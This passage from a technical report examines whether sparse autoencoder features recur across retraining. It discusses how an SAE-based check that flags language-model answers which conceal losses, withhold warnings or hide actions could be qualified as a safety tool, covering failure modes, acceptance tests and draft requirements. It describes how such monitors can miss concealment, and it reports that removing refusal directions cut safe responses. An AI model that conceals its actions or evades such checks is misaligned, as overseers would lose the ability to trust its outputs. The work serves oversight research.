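In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) set the latents' biases by a separate rule and train the other weights as usual. They divide the latents into ten groups, with target firing rates that fall from 10 percent of inputs to 0.1 percent. Every 50 steps, the rule lowers the bias of any latent that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of any that fires on fewer than one input in a million. Latents between these limits keep their biases, so a latent for a rare feature can fire well below its target.

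For a version with a single group, Chen and colleagues prove that training recovers all the true features if the activations are sparse sums of those features and certain other conditions hold. This proof shows that training reaches the best solution, whereas the identifiability theorems only describe that solution. Nobody knows whether a language model's activations meet the conditions, and the proof doesn't cover the ten-group version. Their definition of identifiability also allows one feature to split into several, which could still break a check that relies on a single latent.

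The ten-group version was tested on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B language model, using about 66,000 latents and three seeds. It reconstructed about as well as TopK at equal sparsity, and more of its latents than TopK's had close matches in both other runs. SAEs with an L1 penalty were even more consistent in three of four comparisons, in line with the stability of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, but they reconstructed worse.

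These comparisons cover only the latents with the strongest or most distinctive activations, either the top 0.3 percent (about 200 latents) or the top 0.05 percent (about 33). They leave the consistency of nearly the whole dictionary unmeasured.

### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unstable when trained on text unlike the model's own training data. They had each model generate text from an empty prompt, then trained two TopK SAEs on that text with different seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its Hungarian match in the other SAE.

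The results partly support their suspicion. On Pythia 2.8B, training on the model's own text gave 29 percent shared features, compared with 13 to 22 percent for three collections of instructions and answers, a format Pythia was not trained to follow. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text and two of the three collections all gave 71 percent.

Ordinary web text did at least as well as the model's own text in most comparisons. The Pile gave more shared features on all five models in the second experiment, and FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, did so on four:

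| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

With only two seeds per setting, most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The generated text may also lack variety, since the passages Llama 3.1 8B wrote began with only about 10 percent of the tokens in its vocabulary. Cho and colleagues did find that classifiers built on SAEs trained on the models' own text were the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons, so the method may have other benefits.

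A developer can at least avoid training the SAE only on an unusual kind of text. This could conflict with including many examples of concealment, which are rare in ordinary text but which the SAE needs to learn a good latent for concealment.

### Combining several runs

Mutual feature regularisation, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar features. Jedryszek and Crook explain that a feature that appears in several runs is more likely to reflect something real in the data. Song and colleagues object that the method targets instability without addressing its causes.

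If two SAEs agree because their training loss rewarded agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the feature is real. A fairer test would be to train two groups of SAEs separately and compare an SAE from one group with an SAE from the other.

After each training run, Martin-Linares and Ling keep the latents that contribute most to the model's next-token predictions and freeze their encoder vectors for the next run. According to Jedryszek and Crook, 197 of about 65,000 features persisted through these cycles. The method might suit a developer who wants to preserve a particular latent, but the latent's persistence doesn't show that a fresh run would find it, because training can't change a frozen encoder vector.

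In 2025, Gadgil and colleagues proposed ensembling, which combines the latents of several SAEs into one larger dictionary. If a latent has a reappearance probability $p$ and the runs are independent, a new ensemble of $n$ SAEs contains a counterpart with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An ensemble of three raises the chance from 60 to 94 percent for a latent with $p = 0.6$, but only from 5 to 14 percent for one with $p = 0.05$. Training and running the tool also take about three times as much computation, and the developer has three times as many latents to search. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary avoids the extra computation when the tool runs because it ends as a single SAE of ordinary size.

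### Consistency as a standard measure

Few of these methods would be needed if ordinary SAEs were consistent enough, and Song and colleagues think careful training can bring them close. They argue that researchers should routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Consistent features would make findings easier to replicate and let researchers carry labels over from one SAE to the next. Consistency would also make features learned from private data, which outsiders can't examine, more credible.

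Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of size $F$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos(a_i,\ a'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Because of the absolute value, a vector and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. The two SAEs in the earlier example of a plane show why this can mislead. Every vector in the second is the opposite of a vector in the first, so their PW-MCC is 1, although no latent in one fires on the same inputs as its match in the other. Exact opposites are probably uncommon in real SAEs, but a check that depends on when a latent fires needs a measure that keeps the sign.

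Song and colleagues measured the PW-MCC of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, using 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens. They tried many settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC over three runs, so 0.80 is their best TopK result rather than a typical one.

They also give some evidence that the cosines reflect meaning. A language model scored the similarity of matched latents' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3, though each average comes from only 20 pairs. About 83 percent of all pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

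PW-MCC may also help in choosing the sparsity level. In TopK SAEs, reconstruction always improves as $k$ rises, so reconstruction error can't identify the best value. Song and colleagues report that PW-MCC and, where the true features are known, the match with those features both fall when $k$ is too small or too large.

An average over the dictionary can still hide poor consistency in the features that matter most for a safety check. On artificial data with common and rare groups of features, Song and colleagues found that a group's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power of 1.4. A group twice as common as another therefore got about 2.6 times as many latents, which left few for the rare groups. They recommend also reporting consistency by firing frequency, which would show poor consistency that the average hides.

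Song and colleagues also address the objection that SAE features are only a useful description and are not claimed to be unique. They reply that such a description is more useful if it is stable. They accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but say that a claim about safety needs a measured level of stability. That seems right for a qualified tool, because its user needs to know what retraining may change. However, the stability measure covers only decoder vectors, and Nelson and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder vectors can fire on different inputs.

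### Why the scores can't be ranked

It would be convenient to pick the method with the highest score, but each paper measures something different:

| Method | Data for the score | Measure | Ordinary SAE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE, relaxed | DINOv2 | Mean cosine | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Ordered SAE | Artificial | Mean cosine | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| L2 weight penalty | Pythia 70M | Encoder and decoder above 0.7, living latents only | Under 2% | About 35% |
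| Model's own text | Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder at least 0.7 | 10.7% (the Pile) | 9.1% |

Ordinary TopK SAEs range on the same measure from a mean cosine of 0.54 on DINOv2 to 0.80 on Pythia 160M, so the choice of model and settings can matter as much as a special training method.

A looser test can still give a lower figure. Cho and colleagues' test ignores encoder vectors, yet it gave at most 11 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and Belrose got 30 percent on the closely related Llama 3 8B, using eight times as many latents. Cho and colleagues trained on only 150 million tokens, which may explain their low figure.

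A fair comparison would train every method on the same activations from independent initializations. It would also hold reconstruction error and the number of live latents equal, because a method can raise its percentage of recurring latents simply by killing the ones that don't recur.

The methods also differ widely in how much they have been tested on language models. Fel and colleagues used only image models. Jedryszek and Crook used images of handwritten digits and Pythia 70M, which is tiny by current standards. Ordered SAEs have been tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and bias adaptation on models of up to 1.5 billion. Of the methods in the table, only training on the model's own text has been tried at 8 billion parameters, where it did slightly worse than training on ordinary web text. Even Chen and colleagues' dictionaries are much smaller than the one in Anthropic's audit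 of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Agreement on the wrong features

A training method can make the same features recur in every run without making those features correct. In the extreme case, a developer could fix the decoder vectors at the same random directions in every run, and the dictionaries would match perfectly but contain nothing learned from the model.

Ordinary training can have the same result. In the earlier hedging example, the loss can be lowest when the only latent points about 32 degrees away from the general feature. Every run that reaches this minimum learns the same vector, so the learned latents have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other but only 0.85 with the general feature. Similarly, in absorption, a penalty on activity can lead every run to learn the same general latent with the same gaps.

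Song and colleagues' artificial data are more encouraging. There, PW-MCC rose and fell with the match to the true features and usually stayed below it, so they describe it as a practical lower bound on correctness. Wang and colleagues' results on other artificial data contradict this for three of the four designs they tested. They used 100 features, some far more common than others, and ten seeds:

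| SAE | Mean cosine between runs | Mean cosine with true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

For the first three designs, runs matched each other better than they matched the true features, so they must have shared some errors. A high PW-MCC therefore does not guarantee correct features. The result favors ordered SAEs, because their match with the true features improved even more than the agreement between their runs. But when Wang and colleagues extended Song and colleagues' smaller artificial test, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the other designs.

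The most direct way to answer the objection is to test SAEs against known features, and Fel and colleagues devised such a test with real image models. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and trained an SAE on an image model's activations with exactly one latent per kind of object. They then measured how accurately the best latent for each object detected that object. On DINOv2, relaxed archetypal SAEs scored 94 percent and TopK SAEs 81 percent. A latent that never fired would score 56 to 80 percent, depending on the number of kinds of object, so TopK SAEs did little better on average than latents that never fire. The result supports the archetypal constraint regardless of why it produces high agreement, although in practice nobody knows the right number of latents in advance.

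In a second test, Fel and colleagues compared decoder vectors with the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise its classes. With about 32,000 latents on one model, the average best cosine similarity was 0.56 for the most relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for TopK. This test may favour archetypal SAEs because images of one class tend to form clusters and the method starts from cluster centres.

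Researchers can gather evidence from the model's behaviour without knowing its true features. Li suggests that studies report how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. This would reveal pairs with similar decoder directions but different effects. If both features in a pair make the same mistake, the comparison wouldn't reveal it, so the developer also has to test whether the features have the effect their label describes.

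A copy of the model with random weights is a useful control. Gerasimov and colleagues found hardly any stable latents on such a copy. If a new method produced high agreement on one, the agreement would have to come from the method or the text, since the copy has no learned features to find.

For the invented check, the closest substitute for a known feature is a linear probe trained on answers that people have labelled as concealing or not. The developer could compare the retrained latents with the probe by their directions and by which new answers they flag. The two could differ for harmless reasons, for example because the probe learned a habit of wording in the labelled answers. But if the retrained latents agreed with one another and all missed the same concealing answers that the probe caught, the developer would have evidence of a shared error that comparing seeds could not reveal.

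## What a repeatable qualification would require

No training method yet guarantees that a latent like 14,203 will reappear after retraining, so a developer who wants to qualify the check must decide in advance what counts as the same tool. Nobody appears to have qualified an SAE under DO-330 or ISO 26262, so the developer would have to work out the steps by analogy with ordinary tools.

### Three candidates for the tool

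| Candidate | What stays fixed | What the evidence has to show | What happens after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen dictionary | The SAE's weights, the latent, its label, the threshold and the monitored model | This SAE meets the requirements | The developer has a new tool and qualifies it again |
| The training procedure | The code, data, hyperparameters and rules for choosing a latent and threshold | Nearly every SAE from this procedure meets the requirements | The new SAE goes straight into use |
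| The procedure with an acceptance test | The same, plus the test | An SAE that falls short is very unlikely to pass the test | The new SAE goes into use if it passes |

The last two candidates need a written rule for finding the latent in each new dictionary, such as choosing the latent that best separates concealing from honest answers in a fixed set that people have labelled.

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability, which is how closely results agree when the same laboratory measures the same thing again with the same equipment, from reproducibility, which is how closely they agree when different laboratories measure it with their own equipment. If each retrained SAE counts as a new laboratory, a frozen dictionary needs only repeatability, while the other two candidates also need reproducible verdicts.

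In ISO 5725 the two are linked by variances:

$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

Here $s_r$ is the spread within one laboratory, $s_L$ is the spread between laboratories and $s_R$ is the total. Suppose the check's catch rate, the share of concealing answers it flags, varies by 0.2 percentage points when the check is rerun on the same answers with the same SAE, and by 4 points between retrained SAEs. The total spread is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 4^2}$, or 4.005 points, and perfect repeatability would reduce it only to 4 points.

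### Qualifying one frozen dictionary

A frozen dictionary fits the existing rules best because it is fixed, like version 4.1 of the static analyser. The developer writes operational requirements for the check that uses the dictionary, compares them with the manual review it will replace, then installs the check and tests it where it will be used. At TQL-5, testing the check's verdicts might be enough.

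The developer also has to archive more than the SAE's weights, because the check depends on the exact version of the monitored model, the layer the SAE reads, any rescaling of the activations, the numerical precision and the software. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an early test that used the wrong layer. The paper applied an SAE trained on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to a version trained to follow instructions. The early test read the activations after block 23, where the SAE explained 82 percent of the variance. The SAE's published specification called for block 27, where it explained only 50 percent. The wrong layer scored higher than the right one, so a good reconstruction score can't confirm that the SAE is installed correctly.

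For some SAEs, the finished check is much smaller than the dictionary. With ReLU, the activation of latent 14,203 depends only on its own encoder vector $w$ and bias $b$. Because the threshold $T$ is positive, the rule becomes

$$\text{flag if } \max_t\,(w \cdot x_t + b) > T$$

If the model has 4,096 activations per token, the developer needs to keep only 4,098 numbers and can delete the other 32,767 latents. The check then has the same form as a linear probe, although its weights come from SAE training. JumpReLU gives the same rule if $T$ is at least as high as the latent's own threshold. TopK does not, because latent 14,203 stays active only if it is among the $k$ largest, and that depends on every other latent.

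This difference would matter most at TQL-4, which requires a description of every function in the tool. The developer could describe the ReLU version in a page, but for the TopK version would have to account for 32,767 other latents, each of which could help set the relevant latent to zero.

Rounding can also affect repeatability. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and combine the results in an order that can depend on the chip and on how many requests it is handling.

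*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation. The outputs also differed in length by thousands of tokens, presumably because one changed token altered everything after it. The check can avoid most of this variation by reading a stored answer, because its text is fixed.

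A safety margin can handle the rest. Suppose $T$ is 5 and the activation on any approved machine is within 0.01 of its value on the reference machine. If the check flags everything above 4.99, then on any approved machine it flags every answer that exceeds 5 on the reference machine. An answer at 4.985 on the reference machine might be flagged on one machine but not another, but the requirement allows either result. The FAA's former interpretation of determinism similarly allowed outputs to vary as long as every possible output was correct. No such margin works with TopK, because a tiny rounding difference can push the latent out of the $k$ largest and drop its activation from 5 to 0.

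### The case for freezing everything

If instability arises only between training runs, the developer could avoid it by training the tool once and freezing it. This is the best objection to treating instability as an obstacle, and it holds for repeated use of one tool. A frozen tool gives the same outputs next year as today, and its test results remain valid as long as the model and the kinds of answers being checked stay the same.

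A sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends on an arbitrary seed, and many other dictionaries might have been equally good. This is not in itself a defect in a detector with a measured catch rate. Two teams that write an analyser from the same requirements will also produce different programs, and either could qualify, since DO-330 does not require that another team would have written the same code. The arbitrary choice of seed only limits what the developer can claim beyond the tests.

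Freezing the SAEs also helps when comparing models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps its SAEs fixed while training a model on new tasks, so any change in the latents must come from the model.

Freezing the seed and the training recipe works less well than freezing the weights. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that identical seeds may give different results on different releases or platforms. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) explains that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each draw different random numbers from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that even among five NVIDIA GPU models, which drew identical lists of up to 40,960 random integers, the oldest deviated at 40,961. An SAE with 32,768 latents needs millions of random starting weights, far more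 than 40,960.

Even if two runs start with the same weights, rounding differences can make them produce different results. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the way matrix units in GPUs add numbers depends on their design. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding that changing a single bit in a neural network's starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. It is unclear whether SAEs are as sensitive, since they are much shallower than most networks, but their non-convex loss could let small differences grow.

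Exact rebuilding is possible with special software. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that makes every machine do additions in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They also fixed the order of the training data and computed each random number directly from the seed and its position. Anyone can now repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. The method slows computation somewhat. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so they propose dividing the steps among many auditors.

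An SAE's training data are the monitored model's activations, which also vary with the hardware. To rebuild the SAE, the developer would have to run that model reproducibly too, or store its activations. At two bytes per number, storing 4,096 activations for each of a billion tokens would take about 8.2 terabytes.

Rebuilding an SAE exactly would take the developer considerable effort and recover only what a backup could have preserved. The rebuild is valuable mainly to an outside auditor, who could use it to confirm that the declared procedure produced the weights in use.

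### When the monitored model changes

An SAE with frozen weights fits the model it was trained on, but developers replace models often. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) studied four base models and notes that each had at least two successors within months, including a chat model and a distilled model trained on text written by a stronger model. If the old SAE works on such successors, the developer may not have to retrain it.

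In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inserted SAEs trained on the base version of Mistral-7B into its chat version. By Tsatsos's account, the base SAE recovered 98.85 percent of the chat model's prediction performance, compared with 99.01 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model. However, SAEs trained on one version failed on the other's unusually large activations, which made up less than 1 percent of the total. SAEs also did not transfer between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights differ more than is usual.

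*Gemma Scope* (2024) also found good transfer on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, and found good transfer at every layer it tested except the deepest.

These measures average over many tokens and latents, but the check reads one, and an average can hide large differences. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of base and chat models. SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations only 7 to 8 percent worse. But on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, typically 13 to 17 percent of all tokens, only 10 to 50 percent of the latents active in either model were active in both.

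They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For the base and chat versions of the model, they listed the 64 latents whose activity increased most on harmful instructions. Only five appeared on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat list reduced the chat model's share of safe responses from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. Removing one built from the base list reduced it only to about 70 percent.

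Latent 14,203 could therefore keep its weights but play a different role in the updated model. The old label and threshold would need new evidence even if the reconstruction barely changed. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a milder version of this problem. Base and chat SAEs had similar losses on a Gemma chat model, but the chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the base SAE.

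An SAE trained on the updated model won't necessarily make a better detector. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs from a base model with SAEs from a fine-tuned (further trained) version. The fine-tuned model's SAEs had much lower reconstruction error on average, but the base model's SAEs were far better at recognising machine-written text.

Compression can also change the activations. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 1B after removing half of the model's weights. Unexplained variance rose from 1.1 to 2.4 percent when the pruning method used activations to choose which weights to remove, and to 7.7 percent when it removed the smallest weights. Removing the smallest weights also reduced the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5, so a check could miss answers merely because its latent no longer activated.

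Some methods take less compute than training an SAE from scratch. Kissane and colleagues adapted their base-model SAE to the chat model with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new SAE, and got similar reconstruction with fewer active latents. They did not examine whether the adapted latents were still as interpretable. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) translated SAE weights between models of different sizes by fitting a linear map with an offset between the models' activations.

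*SharedSAE* (2026) attaches new models to an existing set of latents that several models share. These latents reconstructed the activations of an instruction-tuned Llama model and an unrelated Tencent model about as well as each model's own SAE did. The labels could carry over to a new model, but the threshold probably could not, because the strengths of a shared latent's activations correlated at only about 0.79 among the models trained together.

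Tsatsos's own results are a useful comparison because they measure detection. Probes that recognised harmful requests in the base models worked about as well on the successors, although the direction separating harmful from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Their AUC (the same ranking score as AUROC) changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these results don't show that an old threshold would still flag the right answers. On a separate test set, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Still, a developer with a frozen check might do well to test it on the new model before training another SAE.

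### Qualifying the training procedure

If the qualification covered the procedure, the developer could train a new SAE for each new model and use it immediately. Pothon describes a comparable choice for code generators. An engineer can repeat certain checks for every version of the airborne software, or do them once while qualifying the generator and show that the two approaches are equivalent. The one-time approach needs tests that represent all the inputs the generator will receive.

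DO-330 also has a rule for tools used to build other tools. According to Pothon, a tool that could insert an error into the new tool needs the same qualification level as the new tool. By analogy, the training code used to build a TQL-4 check would also need TQL-4.

No finite number of runs can show that every seed gives an acceptable SAE, but they can limit how often one fails, just as 59 retrained SAEs could for a single latent. If a share $f$ of seeds fail, the chance that $n$ independent runs all pass is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence:

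$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The number of training tokens gives a rough idea of how much compute training takes. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens for each SAE, and EleutherAI used 8 billion.

| SAEs trained, all passing | Highest plausible failure rate | Tokens at 1 billion per SAE | Tokens at 8 billion per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 billion | 40 billion |
| 10 | 26% | 10 billion | 80 billion |
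| 59 | 5% | 59 billion | 472 billion |
| 299 | 1% | 299 billion | 2.4 trillion |

A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 SAEs instead of 59 to support the same 5 percent bound. The developer can save computation by running the monitored model once and training every SAE on the same activations, as long as the training runs also vary anything else that might change in practice, such as data order.

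A 5 percent failure rate is high for a tool that goes into use untested. If the developer retrains four times a year for five years, the chance that at least one of the 20 SAEs is unacceptable is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent.

The requirement is even harder to meet if it specifies particular latents. Suppose a check combines five latents, each with a 0.95 probability of reappearing in a new SAE. If they reappear independently, the probability that all five will be present is $0.95^5$, or 77 percent. Without independence, it could be between 75 and 95 percent, depending on how much their absences overlap. Independent latents would each need a reappearance probability of about 0.99 for the combined probability to reach 95 percent. A requirement stated as a catch rate avoids this problem, since a new SAE might detect concealment equally well with different latents.

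The main difficulty is that all 59 SAEs come from one monitored model. They are a fair sample of seeds, but training more of them on that model would not show how results vary between models, and developers usually retrain because they have a new model. To qualify the procedure for future models, a developer would need results from many past models and a reason to expect the next one to resemble them. A company that has released only a few models does not seem able to meet these requirements.

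### Accepting each new dictionary

The developer can instead leave the training procedure unqualified and rely on an acceptance test for each SAE it produces. Retraining can change every weight, so an impact analysis can't isolate an unaffected part the way it could when the analyser's vendor changed only rule 17. The developer has to repeat every test that depends on the weights, though the requirements and labelled answers may still be valid.

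Aviation has a precedent for using a qualified tool to verify an unqualified tool's output. Pothon lists what engineers should consider in that case, including whether the qualified tool covers every relevant objective and whether one error could affect both tools. For an SAE, such an error could come from the labels. If the same language model labels the latents and the test answers, it may miss the same subtle kind of concealment in both, and the SAE would pass. People should therefore label the test answers, or at least check them independently, and the developer should not use those answers to choose the latent or threshold.

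*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes a similar arrangement in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI-based products submit a predetermined change control plan, which states what kinds of changes they may make and what performance would trigger a new submission. An aviation regulator may not accept such a plan. EUROCAE is still developing ED-324, its first dedicated standard for AI in aviation, with a target date of December 2026.

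An acceptance test can show that replacement latents work even if they aren't identical to the originals. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) edited five SAE latents to change the output of Gemma 2 2B and succeeded in 64.78 percent of cases. Editing their closest matches in an SAE trained with another seed succeeded in 64.45 percent, and editing random latents never succeeded. This was probably an easy case, since the matches had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.955 to the originals and editing just one latent worked almost as well as editing five.

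To test whether a new version is equivalent, the developer first has to decide how much worse it may be. Suppose the old check catches 261 of 300 concealing answers and the new one catches 258. Of these, 18 were caught only by the old check and 15 only by the new one. The difference in catch rate is −1 percentage point, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{300}\sqrt{18 + 15 - \frac{(18-15)^2}{300}} \approx 0.019$$

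or 1.9 points. At 95 percent confidence, the new check could be up to 4.1 points worse. It passes if the developer had set a limit of 5 points and fails if the limit was 3. A result of "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a very small test could hardly ever find one.

The developer should also read the 18 answers that only the old check caught. If 12 of them hide losses from investors, a more specific latent has probably absorbed these cases, leaving a serious gap that doesn't show up in the average.

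Repeated attempts can defeat the purpose of the test. If each unacceptable SAE has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer who trains ten of them and tests each on fresh answers has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts. The developer can compare any number of SAEs on one set of answers, then test only the chosen SAE on a second set held back until then.

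The procedure with an acceptance test seems the most practical of the three candidates for a model that changes often. The frozen dictionary is simpler for a model that will be used unchanged for years.

### Draft requirements for the invented check

Tool qualification aims for at least as much confidence as the work the tool replaces. The developer should therefore find out first how well people detect concealment. Suppose trained reviewers, working without the check, catch 80 percent of the concealing answers. The developer could then write operational requirements like these, in which all the figures are invented:

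1. The check flags at least 80 percent of answers that conceal something, according to a written definition with examples.
2. It flags at least 70 percent of each of three kinds of concealment: hidden losses, withheld warnings and actions that the model hides from the user.
3. It flags at most 2 percent of other answers.
4. On every approved machine, it flags each answer whose highest activation exceeds $T$ on the reference machine.
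5. It judges English answers of up to 2,000 tokens from the named version of the model. All other answers go to a human reviewer.
6. If the installed model or software does not match the archived record, every answer goes to a human reviewer.

These requirements omit latent 14,203 because its number belongs in the configuration record with the SAE's weights, where the developer can change it without rewriting the requirements. The second requirement is needed because a good overall detection rate could hide a failure to detect one kind of concealment. The last two require human involvement wherever the evidence does not apply.

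The acceptance test has to allow for luck. These results would support the first three requirements at 95 percent confidence, if the test answers were random samples of their kinds:

| Requirement | Test answers | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of concealing answers flagged | 300 concealing answers | At least 252 flagged |
| At least 70% of each kind flagged | 100 of each kind | At least 78 of each kind flagged |
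| At most 2% of other answers flagged | 10,000 other answers | At most 176 flagged |

To pass reliably, an SAE must perform somewhat better than the conditions require. One with a true overall catch rate of 84 percent would meet the first condition only about half the time, while one at 88 percent would meet it about 98 percent of the time. The developer would need more test answers to relax the condition without weakening the claim.

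Answers in which the model conceals something may be hard to find. If they make up one in 1,000 ordinary answers, the developer would have to label about 300,000 answers to get 300 examples. Constructing situations that make concealment more likely would take less work, but the test would then support a narrower claim, since concealment may look different in ordinary use.

A written list of triggers would tell the developer when to repeat the work:

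| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New GPU type or software version, same weights | Detection results, if the stored answers get acceptable verdicts | Run the stored answers again and remeasure the margin for rounding |
| Updated or compressed model, same SAE | Requirements and test situations | Collect and label the new model's answers, reset $T$ and run the full acceptance test |
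| New SAE with another seed, setting or training text | Requirements and labelled answers, if the model is unchanged | Find and label a latent, set $T$ and run the full acceptance test |
| New language, user group or kind of task | Weights and hardware records | Review the requirements and test on new labelled answers |
| A concealing answer that the check cleared | Results for unrelated kinds of concealment | Add it to the known problems and test similar answers |

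The last trigger works only if somebody reviews cleared answers. The developer could send reviewers a random sample, but it would reveal little about rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 conceals something and the check misses a fifth of these, about one cleared answer in 5,000 conceals something. Reviewers would find roughly two such answers in a sample of 10,000, assuming they recognised both.

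If no latent in a new dictionary passes, the developer can test the old check on the new model or train a linear probe on the labelled answers. Either would have to pass the same acceptance test, and until one did, people would have to go back to reading every answer.
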